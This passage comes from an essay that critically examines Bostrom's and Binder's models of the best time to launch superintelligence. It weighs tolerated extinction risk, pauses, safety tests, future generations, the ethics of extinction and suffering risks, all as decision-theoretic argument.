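The starting risk does not appear in this formula. It affects how long people must wait for the risk to become low enough, but not how low it has to be.

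If r is 0.105, the formula gives a tolerated risk of about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 9.4 years to fall that far. Launching at once would give people 700 expected years of life, while waiting would give them about 910, even though roughly a fifth of them would die during the wait.

| Risk removed by safety work each year | Tolerated risk at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
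|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, people soon have a safe system and don't need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, many die during the wait while the risk barely falls. The table also shows how far the tolerated risk falls below 97% when waiting makes the system safer.

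### How many people die during the wait

The death rate in this model is too high for the question the model is used to answer. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by taking an average of 40 remaining years and assuming that people are equally likely to die in each year. But most people die old, so relatively few of those alive today will die in the next decade. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people.

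Putting that rate into the formula, with safety work still removing 10% of the risk each year, lowers the tolerated risk from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 50%, people should then wait about 20 years rather than 9.4, or somewhat less because today's population would age during the wait and die at a higher rate. Bostrom does not make this calculation. It doesn't change the 97% limit, which depends only on average lifespans, but it considerably weakens the case for an early launch.

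The difference between individuals is even larger. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, as many people in their late eighties have, should tolerate a risk of about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so the formula gives her a tolerated risk of zero. As long as safety is improving, she lives longer on average if the launch happens next year rather than this year. That will change as she ages, but if she cares only about her own lifespan, she can have good reason to oppose a launch for decades.

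### Discounting and quality of life

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now has a higher expected value than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%.

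He also considers how good the extra years would be. If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the same limit rises to about 72%, because people have more to gain. But they also have more to lose if the launch kills them, so a better future doesn't justify every launch. With a 3% discount rate and safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year, the tolerated risk stays below about 34% however good the future is.

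Discounting future years can favor either delaying superintelligence or building it sooner. If superintelligence only lengthens life, people who discount more should wait longer, because most of the extra years are far away and the danger is immediate. If it makes life much better straight away, discounting more becomes a reason to build it sooner.

Bostrom's last adjustment accounts for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. The table below shows how all these adjustments affect one case, in which the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of it each year.

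| What the model counts | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with extra years worth less to those who have many | 8.4 years | 21% |

The adjustments partly cancel out, and Bostrom takes this as a sign that the general pattern is robust. The pattern does hold across the values he tries, but all four rows use the same death rate of 2.5%. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, the risk at launch in the third row would fall from 25% to about 16%.

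### How much are extra centuries worth?

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. Bostrom uses this example to explain why a lifespan 35 times as long may not be 35 times as valuable. He represents the value of x years as x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the curvature. Every year counts equally when γ is zero, and each additional year adds less value as γ rises.

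The choice of γ matters a great deal. If the only options are launching now or never, and we treat the lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years as certain, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ). The same function gives the lifespan that someone with 40 years left would need to be offered before accepting a 50% risk of immediate death. Bostrom doesn't publish the figures below, but they follow from his function.

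| Curvature (γ) | Highest acceptable extinction risk | Lifespan that would justify the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 80 years |
| 0.26 (Bostrom's main value) | 93% | 102 years |
| 0.5 | 83% | 160 years |
| 0.9 | 30% | About 41,000 years |

Bostrom takes 0.26 from research in health economics, where estimates range from about 0.15 to 0.35. But those estimates come from choices about lives of ordinary length. A person might value another decade almost as much as the last one and still care little whether she lives 500 years or 1,400. She might also refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of living 102 more years, as I suspect many people would. If so, her curvature is higher than 0.26, at least for a gamble this large.

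Bostrom does try a different function, in which people become more cautious as the possible gain grows, and finds similar waiting times. But he applies it after discounting future years and doubling the quality of life, which makes the possible gain worth only about 65 years of life at today's quality. The test is therefore weak evidence of how people would value a thousand more years. Discounting also compounds the effect of curvature. With his 3% rate, a life twice as good and a curvature of 0.9, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls to about 12%, which is within the range of risks that developers themselves have quoted.

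Curvature can't be much higher than this, at least with Bostrom's function. At 1 or above, the function rules out accepting even the smallest chance of immediate death, no matter how many extra years a person might gain. People don't live by that rule, since they accept a small chance of death when they cross a road. A person could also give the worst outcome more weight than its probability warrants, which is an attitude to risk separate from curvature.

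### Longer lives and richer lives

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. When AI also reduces mortality, the planner can accept a much higher total risk.

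A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose that each year AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. The planner wants the best standard of living when the growth stops, allowing for the chance that nobody survives.

If doubling someone's wealth always adds the same amount to their welfare (a curvature of 1), the planner should run the AI for 40 years, at a total risk of 33%. With a curvature of 2, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Curvature here describes the value of spending within a year, not the value of additional years, so these curvatures aren't comparable with Bostrom's 0.26.

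With a curvature of 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one sixth more valuable than it is now, so people should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 14% for that wealth. If superintelligence also doubled their lifespans, and they valued the extra years fully, the limit would be 57%.

For people who are already fairly comfortable, most of the case for accepting a large risk comes from the prospect of longer and healthier lives. Developers often promise both this and great wealth, but if superintelligence brought the wealth without slowing ageing, the argument would support only much smaller risks. People who lack food or medicine have far more to gain from wealth than the average suggests.

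### Moving fast, then pausing

Under the assumptions so far, safety improves at a steady rate and people can launch a superintelligence whenever they like. But nobody has one yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that.

He expects safety work to go faster at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, drops to 25% a year for one year, and then returns to 5%.

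If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 39% when the system is ready, 27% four months into the pause, and 20% a year after that. Bostrom finds that it is best to launch at that point, after a pause of 1.3 years, because waiting longer would add little safety.

He then considers what people should do if they can shorten Phase 1. In the same scenario, they should skip the five years altogether if they can, build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch is then 26% rather than 20%, but the launch comes five years sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it.

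This advice depends on the burst of safety progress. If progress stayed at 5% throughout, reaching Phase 2 early would have no special advantage. Shane Legg's 2008 argument that people who study safety without a concrete design will miss something important supports expecting a burst. Yudkowsky's reply to Legg counts against it. If safety depends on the whole design, researchers may examine the finished system and discover only that they need to start again. Bostrom's rates of 70% and 25% are assumptions, and nobody can measure them before such a system exists.

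Pausing is also difficult in practice. Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause may be one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. But he says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months, which is much shorter than 1.3 years. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he worries that it might come too early, push the work towards less careful developers, or turn into a permanent ban. If hurrying through Phase 1 narrows the leader's lead, it may also prevent the pause that was supposed to make hurrying acceptable.

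Bostrom also considers how the death rate affects the best length of the pause. The pause should be shorter if AI systems that fall short of superintelligence made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people create biological weapons, and longer if ordinary medicine greatly reduced mortality. In the scenario above, cutting the death rate to 1 in 1,400 once the system is ready lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

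### What safety tests add

In these models, people know how dangerous the system is, but Bostrom also models the case where they don't. The risk when the system is ready is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing a test, so passing once is only weak evidence that it is safe, but a very dangerous system will usually fail several times.

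If developers can test the system, they should let the results determine when to launch instead of setting a date in advance. They should launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. In the scenario with a five-year Phase 1, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, because reassuring results make some early launches worthwhile.

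Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Even under the best policy, where developers test the system and respond perfectly, the average risk at launch ranges from 4% to 21% across his eight scenarios, which is far from safe by ordinary standards.

### Priority for the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them can't wait for a safer attempt.

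One might object that an 85-year-old has already had a long life, so a child has the stronger claim. Bostrom calls a version of this idea the full cup, on which living much beyond about seventy adds little to a life. If he accepted it, the best launch date would be significantly later, because the old would have less to gain and the young would risk losing the decades that matter most.

He rejects the idea because old age now usually brings illness and loss, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, even in poor health.

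But he identifies the worse off by how their lives would go without superintelligence. If the launch fails, a five-year-old will have lived only five years, eighty fewer than the 85-year-old. A prioritarian who instead identifies the worse off by how lives actually turn out will be especially concerned to avoid that result, which would affect every child on Earth, and may therefore favour waiting.

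### If the risk is a share of people killed

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the probability of extinction could stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. One reader of the paper asked whether anyone would kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, and the reader thought the gamble was if anything worse, since it would probably leave no survivors.

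Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models take more into account. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Killing some people so that others can live for centuries also produces extreme inequality, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

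The reader answered that the problem remains even when the risk is lower. If the danger starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of it each year, then under the timing model it is best to launch once the danger has fallen to 32%. That would be equivalent to killing nearly a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

I think the objection succeeds against anyone who infers from a rise in life expectancy that a launch is permissible. Bostrom can fairly reply that he does not draw this inference. But his distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less helpful to developers. A government that declines to stop AI research might be said to allow it, but a company that launches a superintelligence is itself acting. The company can say that it doesn't know that anyone will die, and that each person had a chance of benefiting. Whether that is enough depends on what people owe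 each other, which we can't settle by calculating an average.

### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that the models leave out most of what people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. In the surgery analogy, he wrote, this is like a planner deciding on the operation without considering the patient's preferences.

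Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents want a safer launch for their grandchildren and younger people want an earlier one for their grandparents. He added that AI might also help people understand the world better. He said the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis of extinction, which he had planned but left out. As for the patient, he thought one could study the options without deciding who should choose between them.

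Setting aside people's wish for humanity to survive is a serious omission, even on a person-affecting view. If a woman alive today wants humanity to continue after her death, extinction would frustrate that wish. One can count her preference without counting the interests of anyone who does not yet exist.

Another reader tested how much this might matter in the case where the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes 10% of it each year. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, the best launch date would move from 8 months away to 11 years away. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

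Near the best date, waiting longer lowers the average person's expected value only slightly, because the improvement in safety almost offsets each year's deaths. Even a modest concern for humanity's future can therefore justify a much longer wait. But the loss falls mostly on people who die before the launch, and they might not consider it small.

Oliver Habryka criticized the person-affecting view itself. He compared it to the outlook of someone who would kill anyone in pursuit of a goal, and argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future than about the present, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

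Habryka's comparison is unfair to people who hold the view, since they can care deeply about every person alive. But he is right that Bostrom's evidence doesn't support the models. A government that spends most of its money on present citizens may still regard extinction as a disaster for reasons beyond its effect on how long those citizens live.

### Living longer without superintelligence

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it treats superintelligence as almost the only route to a much longer life. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing in the next few decades, perhaps with help from AI systems that are far less capable or more specialised. Some also mentioned cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom models a fall in mortality, as in the 6.3-year pause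 above, but does not estimate how likely it is.

The probability of a breakthrough in ordinary medicine could matter a lot. If there were an even chance that it would give everyone alive today the same 1,400 years, never launching would be worth 720 expected years instead of 40, and the limit for launching immediately would fall from 97% to 49%. With a 10% chance, the limit would be 87%.

Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He doubted that many people would choose cryonics, even if current methods work, and noted that research on ageing has been slow so far. He also thought that AI might speed up this research before it becomes superintelligent, which gave him another reason to prefer a late pause to an early one.

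That is a reasonable argument against stopping all AI research now, but a weak one for building superintelligence. If less capable systems can help researchers slow ageing, developers could build those systems first, and the people who gained extra decades could wait longer for a safer launch of superintelligence.

Bostrom's average also assumes that everyone gets the new treatments. One reader pointed out that only a few thousand billionaires might get them, and then the average person would gain almost nothing while still facing the whole risk. New medicines usually become cheaper, so this is probably too pessimistic for the long run, but people who die before the price falls won't benefit.

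### Will people quote it as policy?

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as support for building AI faster, whatever disclaimers it contained. Bostrom called this plausible. He said the same was true of much of his other work, and that he had no particular talent for staying on message.

Habryka thought the paper's wording was partly to blame. Bostrom states in his conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy, without adding that this holds only if we ignore everything except the interests of existing people. He also says the analysis supports no particular policy, but shortly afterwards offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson.

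The paper advises moving swiftly after setting aside the survival of future generations. A philosopher may study one consideration at a time, and readers who ignore a plain disclaimer are partly responsible for what they conclude. But the paper also recommends a course of action, so a developer who quotes its slogan to justify hurrying would need to show that the advice still holds once future generations' survival counts.

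## Future generations, extinction and outcomes worse than extinction

Bostrom's 2026 timing model leaves out future generations, who could be so numerous that counting them changes the answer. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying its settlement of the universe.

### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year that humanity stays on Earth wastes energy that could have supported people elsewhere. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. Computers powered by all the supercluster's stars could then run about 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If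 each life lasts a century, every century of delay prevents about 10³⁸ lives, or around 10²⁹ per second.

Someone might doubt that a simulated person would be conscious, so Bostrom also gives a figure for people with ordinary bodies. Ten billion of them around each star would make 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

These numbers matter morally only if several assumptions hold. The lives must be worth living. Value must add up across people, so that one more happy life counts for as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. A life must count equally whenever it is lived. Bostrom thinks weaker versions of the last two assumptions would be enough, because the numbers are so large.

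Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though all this looks like an argument for hurrying. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, but people today can delay technology by years or decades at most. If humanity could use the supercluster for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of that time, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. This is roughly how Bostrom reaches his claim that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

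Extinction can prevent an enormous number of future lives even if nobody ever leaves Earth. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1983 calculation that 500 trillion more people could live here if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population. On that estimate, each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of five trillion future lives, compared with 80 million expected deaths among people alive today.

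Bostrom reaches a less definite conclusion for those who hold a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see other stars settled, extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life, a disaster he considers comparable in scale to poverty and disease. If people have even a 1% chance of living that long, they have an astronomical amount to gain, but they also have a reason to hurry because they must survive until the benefits arrive. He developed this second possibility in the 2026 model.

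### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom turned his conclusion into a rule of thumb for people trying to do the most good impartially. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, object that maxipok relies on the assumption that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many futures fall in between, people can do a great deal of good by improving the future as well as by preventing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. Someone following maxipok would choose the world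 government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

Bostrom has suggested that a sufficiently good civilisation would gradually approach the best possible one, in which case a 5% loss would not last. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

The objection matters to the decision to launch because superintelligence could give its owner permanent power. Suppose a company can launch now at a 5% risk of catastrophe and, if it succeeds, rule indefinitely over a future worth 50% of the best possible one. If it waits for governments to agree on how to share control, other dangers raise the total risk to 8%, but a successful launch leads to a future worth 90% of the best. Under maxipok the company should launch now, even though waiting has the higher expected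 value, at about 83% of the value of the best future compared with 48%.

Even so, when the risk of catastrophe is large, reducing it will often matter most. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% would justify any permanent loss in the future's quality smaller than about 16%.

### Waiting when other dangers remain

Bostrom counts only the lives that delay wastes when he calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. He leaves out the chance that something else drives humanity extinct during the delay. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a year of delay loses a thousandth of the future in expectation, a million times more than the billionth wasted by starting a year later. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth roughly ten years of delay.

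Damon Binder proposed a simple model of this choice in 2021. People can launch a superintelligence whenever they like. If it is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome. In the notation of the timing model, with a yearly background risk of h, launching after t years succeeds with probability

P(t) = exp(−ht) × (1 − p₀ exp(−rt))

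The first factor is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. When the risk at launch is p, waiting another year lowers it by about rp. Waiting also exposes humanity to a chance h of losing a future that it would otherwise have secured with probability 1 − p. The best time to launch comes when rp = h(1 − p), which gives

p = h/(h + r)

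If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, as before (r = 0.105), and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the tolerated risk is about 0.9%. The table shows the formula's results for other background risks, with a launch risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly background risk | Tolerated risk at launch | Wait | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years | 99% |
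| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 0.3% | 2.8% | 27 years | 90% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |

For people alive today, with the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's timing model gave a tolerated risk of 19%, about twenty times Binder's 0.9%. Neither Binder nor Bostrom makes this comparison, but the gap follows from their formulas. Bostrom's was (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after the launch. Binder's is the same formula with humanity in place of the person and no danger after the launch. A person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance each year of dying and losing everything that superintelligence could give them. Humanity's yearly chance of losing its future is only 0.1%, because new people are born as others die. Using the actual death rate of about 0.8% lowers Bostrom's figure to about 6%, which is six or seven times Binder's.

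Deaths during the wait still count against waiting. After 38 years, most people now over fifty would be dead, and an earlier successful launch might have saved them. Binder's model gives these deaths no weight, on the assumption that the future at stake is so valuable that nothing before the launch matters by comparison.

#### How long the background risk lasts

Binder finds that if the background risk of extinction never falls below some minimum above zero, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous it is, because a yearly risk that never goes away destroys humanity sooner or later. But the dangers behind that risk might fade as people learn to control them. If they carried a 0.1% yearly risk for one more century and then disappeared, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving without superintelligence. If its future would then be just as good, people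 should never launch at a risk above about 10%.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the future is as large as Bostrom assumes. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, future centuries are less valuable if risk stays high, because humanity is less likely to reach them. If the risk were 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last only another thousand years, far less than a billion. Preventing one catastrophe is therefore overwhelmingly valuable only if most of the later risk goes away.

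Superintelligence might end the background risk to humanity, as Binder assumes. If it only halved that risk, humanity could expect 2,000 more years instead of 1,000, and launching would be better than never launching only if the risk from launching were below 50%. The risk worth accepting at the best launch date would fall from 0.9% to about 0.5%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would protect humanity from most dangers can therefore accept more risk than someone who thinks it would remove only a few.

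The answer also depends on how dangerous the world is without advanced AI. *Differential technological development* presents a simple model based on a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. The model suggests that getting advanced AI sooner could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the worst risks, because people would spend less time facing the other risks. Nobody knows the yearly background risk within a factor of ten, so nobody knows the tolerable risk from AI that precisely either.

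#### When the builder has more to fear than humanity

Binder points out that governments and companies may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that faces a 1% yearly chance of destruction would tolerate an 8.7% risk at launch, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is below 1%. Publishing safety research can therefore backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 12% to 6%, that government might launch immediately instead of waiting.

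A launch can therefore be rational for the government that orders it but a bad gamble for everyone else. It doesn't follow that safety research is harmful on balance, since a larger improvement might bring the risk below both thresholds.

### How bad would extinction be?

Binder's result depends on the loss of future generations being much worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Torres, a philosopher who doubts the usual arguments that AI will kill everyone, asks what would be bad about it if it happened. They separate the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and describe three positions:

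- On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Nobody exists afterwards to be harmed by humanity's absence.
- On a further-loss view, being extinct is an additional loss. Besides future happiness, people who hold this view may care about art, science, unfinished projects or the existence of beings who can act morally.
- On a pro-extinctionist view, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, usually because of the suffering in human life or the damage people do to nature.

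If a superintelligence persuaded everyone, with honest arguments, not to have children, humanity would die out over about 120 years without anyone dying early. Someone with an equivalence view would see nothing bad in this. Someone with a further-loss view might call it a tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it.

By contrast, most people in all three groups agree that a launch that killed everyone would be terrible. Torres leans towards an equivalence view and argues that people struggle to grasp how bad eight billion deaths would be. Torres adds that people might feel unusual despair as humanity died out, since nobody could take comfort in the thought that their children, their country or anything else they cared about would survive.

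Developers can't dismiss the danger merely by rejecting concern for future generations, because a catastrophe could still kill everyone alive. They can argue only that the loss would be smaller, which would justify a larger risk. On an equivalence view, extinction is no worse than the deaths that bring it about, so killing everyone is worse than killing 99% of humanity only because of the last 1% of deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone ends human history.

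Someone can hold a further-loss view without accepting Bostrom's numbers. They might think that the end of humanity would make the catastrophe only twice as bad as the deaths alone. They would then wait longer than Bostrom's 2026 model recommends, but would have no reason to wait for the risk to fall as low as Binder's 0.9%. Contractualists such as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also tend towards an equivalence view, though they ask what people could reasonably reject rather than how much value an outcome contains.

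Pro-extinctionism does even less to justify building advanced AI. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that human extinction would be good, but he accepts only what he calls dying-extinction, in which people stop having children, and rejects killing-extinction. A few radicals, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, favour killing everyone for the sake of the environment. Their view gives a developer little reason to launch a superintelligence, since nobody has shown that an AI that destroyed humanity would spare other animals.

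### Would valuable AI successors make up for it?

Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include machines. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", and one by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that includes non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. Under such definitions, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Torres compares this to genocide rather than the murder of everyone, and warns that people who want to prevent "human extinction" may want very different things.

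The definition leaves open how good the outcome would be. On a view that simply adds up happiness, AI successors with rich and happy lives could make up for the loss of future humans. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ would find it hard to object that the successors live on computers, since the people in that figure would too. The deaths of eight billion people would still be bad, but the successors' lives might outweigh them.

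An AI that kills everyone may have no experiences at all, though, or may have miserable ones. Achieving its goals doesn't show that its existence is good for it, just as a thermostat gains nothing by keeping a room warm. In Binder's model, a 10% chance that the AI's future would be as valuable as the one humanity lost would raise the tolerated risk only from 0.94% to 1.04%. A 50% chance would only double the original figure. Carelessness could be acceptable in this model only if it were nearly certain that the successors would be valuable.

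An equivalence theorist would also object that happy successors cannot compensate the people whom the launch killed. Someone who cares particularly about human languages, families and traditions may see the successors as a separate good that does not replace them. Both objections apply to the Cosmists whom Hugo de Garis described, who would accept the end of humanity to create greater minds.

Trying to create good successors may still be worthwhile in case humanity dies out for other reasons. That is a reason to find out whether AI systems can have good lives before anyone launches one that might replace us.

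### Outcomes worse than extinction

A launch could also lead to lasting suffering on an enormous scale, a danger that researchers call a suffering risk, or s-risk. Vinge raised the possibility in 1993 when he wondered whether extinction was the worst that could happen. A dictator with permanent control of a superintelligence might torture opponents indefinitely. A computer that can run 10²⁵ happy minds can also run that many miserable ones, so future societies might create vast numbers of conscious programs and treat them badly.

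Binder leaves this possibility out of his calculations to keep them simple. To see what difference it can make, suppose that a flourishing future is worth 1, extinction 0 and lasting mass suffering −k. Suppose also that if nobody launches, the future is worth 0.3 on average, allowing for other catastrophes and a less prosperous world, and that a launch has an 80% chance of leading to flourishing, a 19% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of mass suffering. The expected value of launching is then 0.8 − 0.01k, which is higher than 0.3 only if k is below 50.

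The limit of 50 depends heavily on the probabilities. It rises to 500 if the chance of suffering is 0.1% and the chance of extinction is 19.9%, and falls to 10 if those chances are 5% and 15%. Refusing to launch may also risk mass suffering, for instance under a permanent dictatorship supported by less capable AI. If that risk were 0.5%, and the rest of the no-launch future still contributed 0.3, the limit would rise from 50 to 100.

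#### How people choose k

A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, would set k at 1 if the bad future had as many people as the good one and their suffering was as intense as the happiness of people in the good future. One reason to set k higher is that the worst pain seems far more intense than the greatest pleasure. Someone can test this by asking how many happy days would make up for one day of torture. If the answer is 100, the launch in the example is a bad gamble.

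Many suffering-focused philosophers reject the assumption behind this way of choosing k. Some hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, so k has no finite value. Simon Knutsson goes further and denies that anything has positive value, so on his view flourishing can't be worth 1. Torres reports that Knutsson calls an empty world the best possible one but would not call it good. Torres, too, thinks that suffering counts for more than happiness, but offers this only as a personal opinion.

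That opinion came up in an exchange about how bad the world is. Torres lists figures on hunger, lead poisoning and slavery that a pro-extinctionist could cite. A reviewer of the paper replied that the world is making progress if people's lives improve overall and more people are well off, even if the number who suffer also rises. Torres was not persuaded. The exchange shows that better statistics alone would not settle k, because two people can agree on how many are hungry and how many are happy and still weigh them differently.

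Critics also object to what very high values of k imply about extinction. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that if morality requires only that we minimise suffering, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. The same problem arises for a launch if k has no finite value. The better option is then whichever has the lower chance of mass suffering, regardless of the chances of flourishing or extinction. A launch with a 99% chance of extinction would be better than a safe alternative if it lowered the chance of mass suffering from 1% to 0.9%.

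A suffering-focused philosopher can avoid that conclusion by adding a rule against killing, as Benatar does. But the rule would also forbid many dangerous launches, whatever the value of k.

One can give suffering great weight without giving it infinite weight. Someone who sets k at 20 would accept the launch in the example but refuse it if the chance of suffering rose from 1% to 3%, with a matching fall in the chance of extinction. For them, a safety measure that turned a risk of suffering into a risk of extinction would be well worth having, although it would not lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, the two outcomes count the same because both are existential catastrophes, so the principle leaves out one of the most important differences between failures.

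### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Because future populations could be so large, even a very small chance of affecting them can dominate an expected-value calculation. In a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but whatever small probability you give his story, he can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

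*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to say how we should weigh tiny chances of enormous rewards. In its story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%. Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises a number of years written as a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

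There are three ways to respond, each with an unattractive consequence:

- A reckless theory supports every trade, so it recommends giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A timid theory permits refusing some trade even if the reward could be increased without limit and the extra risk is tiny.
- A non-transitive theory allows that each ticket is better than the one before, but denies that the last must be better than the first.

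Someone who maximizes expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit, and timid if it has one. An upper limit is appealing in some cases. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom on a restored Earth, and observes that it would defy common sense to risk that future for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If humanity could reach such a future without superintelligence, and it was worth 95% of the best possible one, launching superintelligence would have the higher expected value only if the risk of extinction was below 5%.

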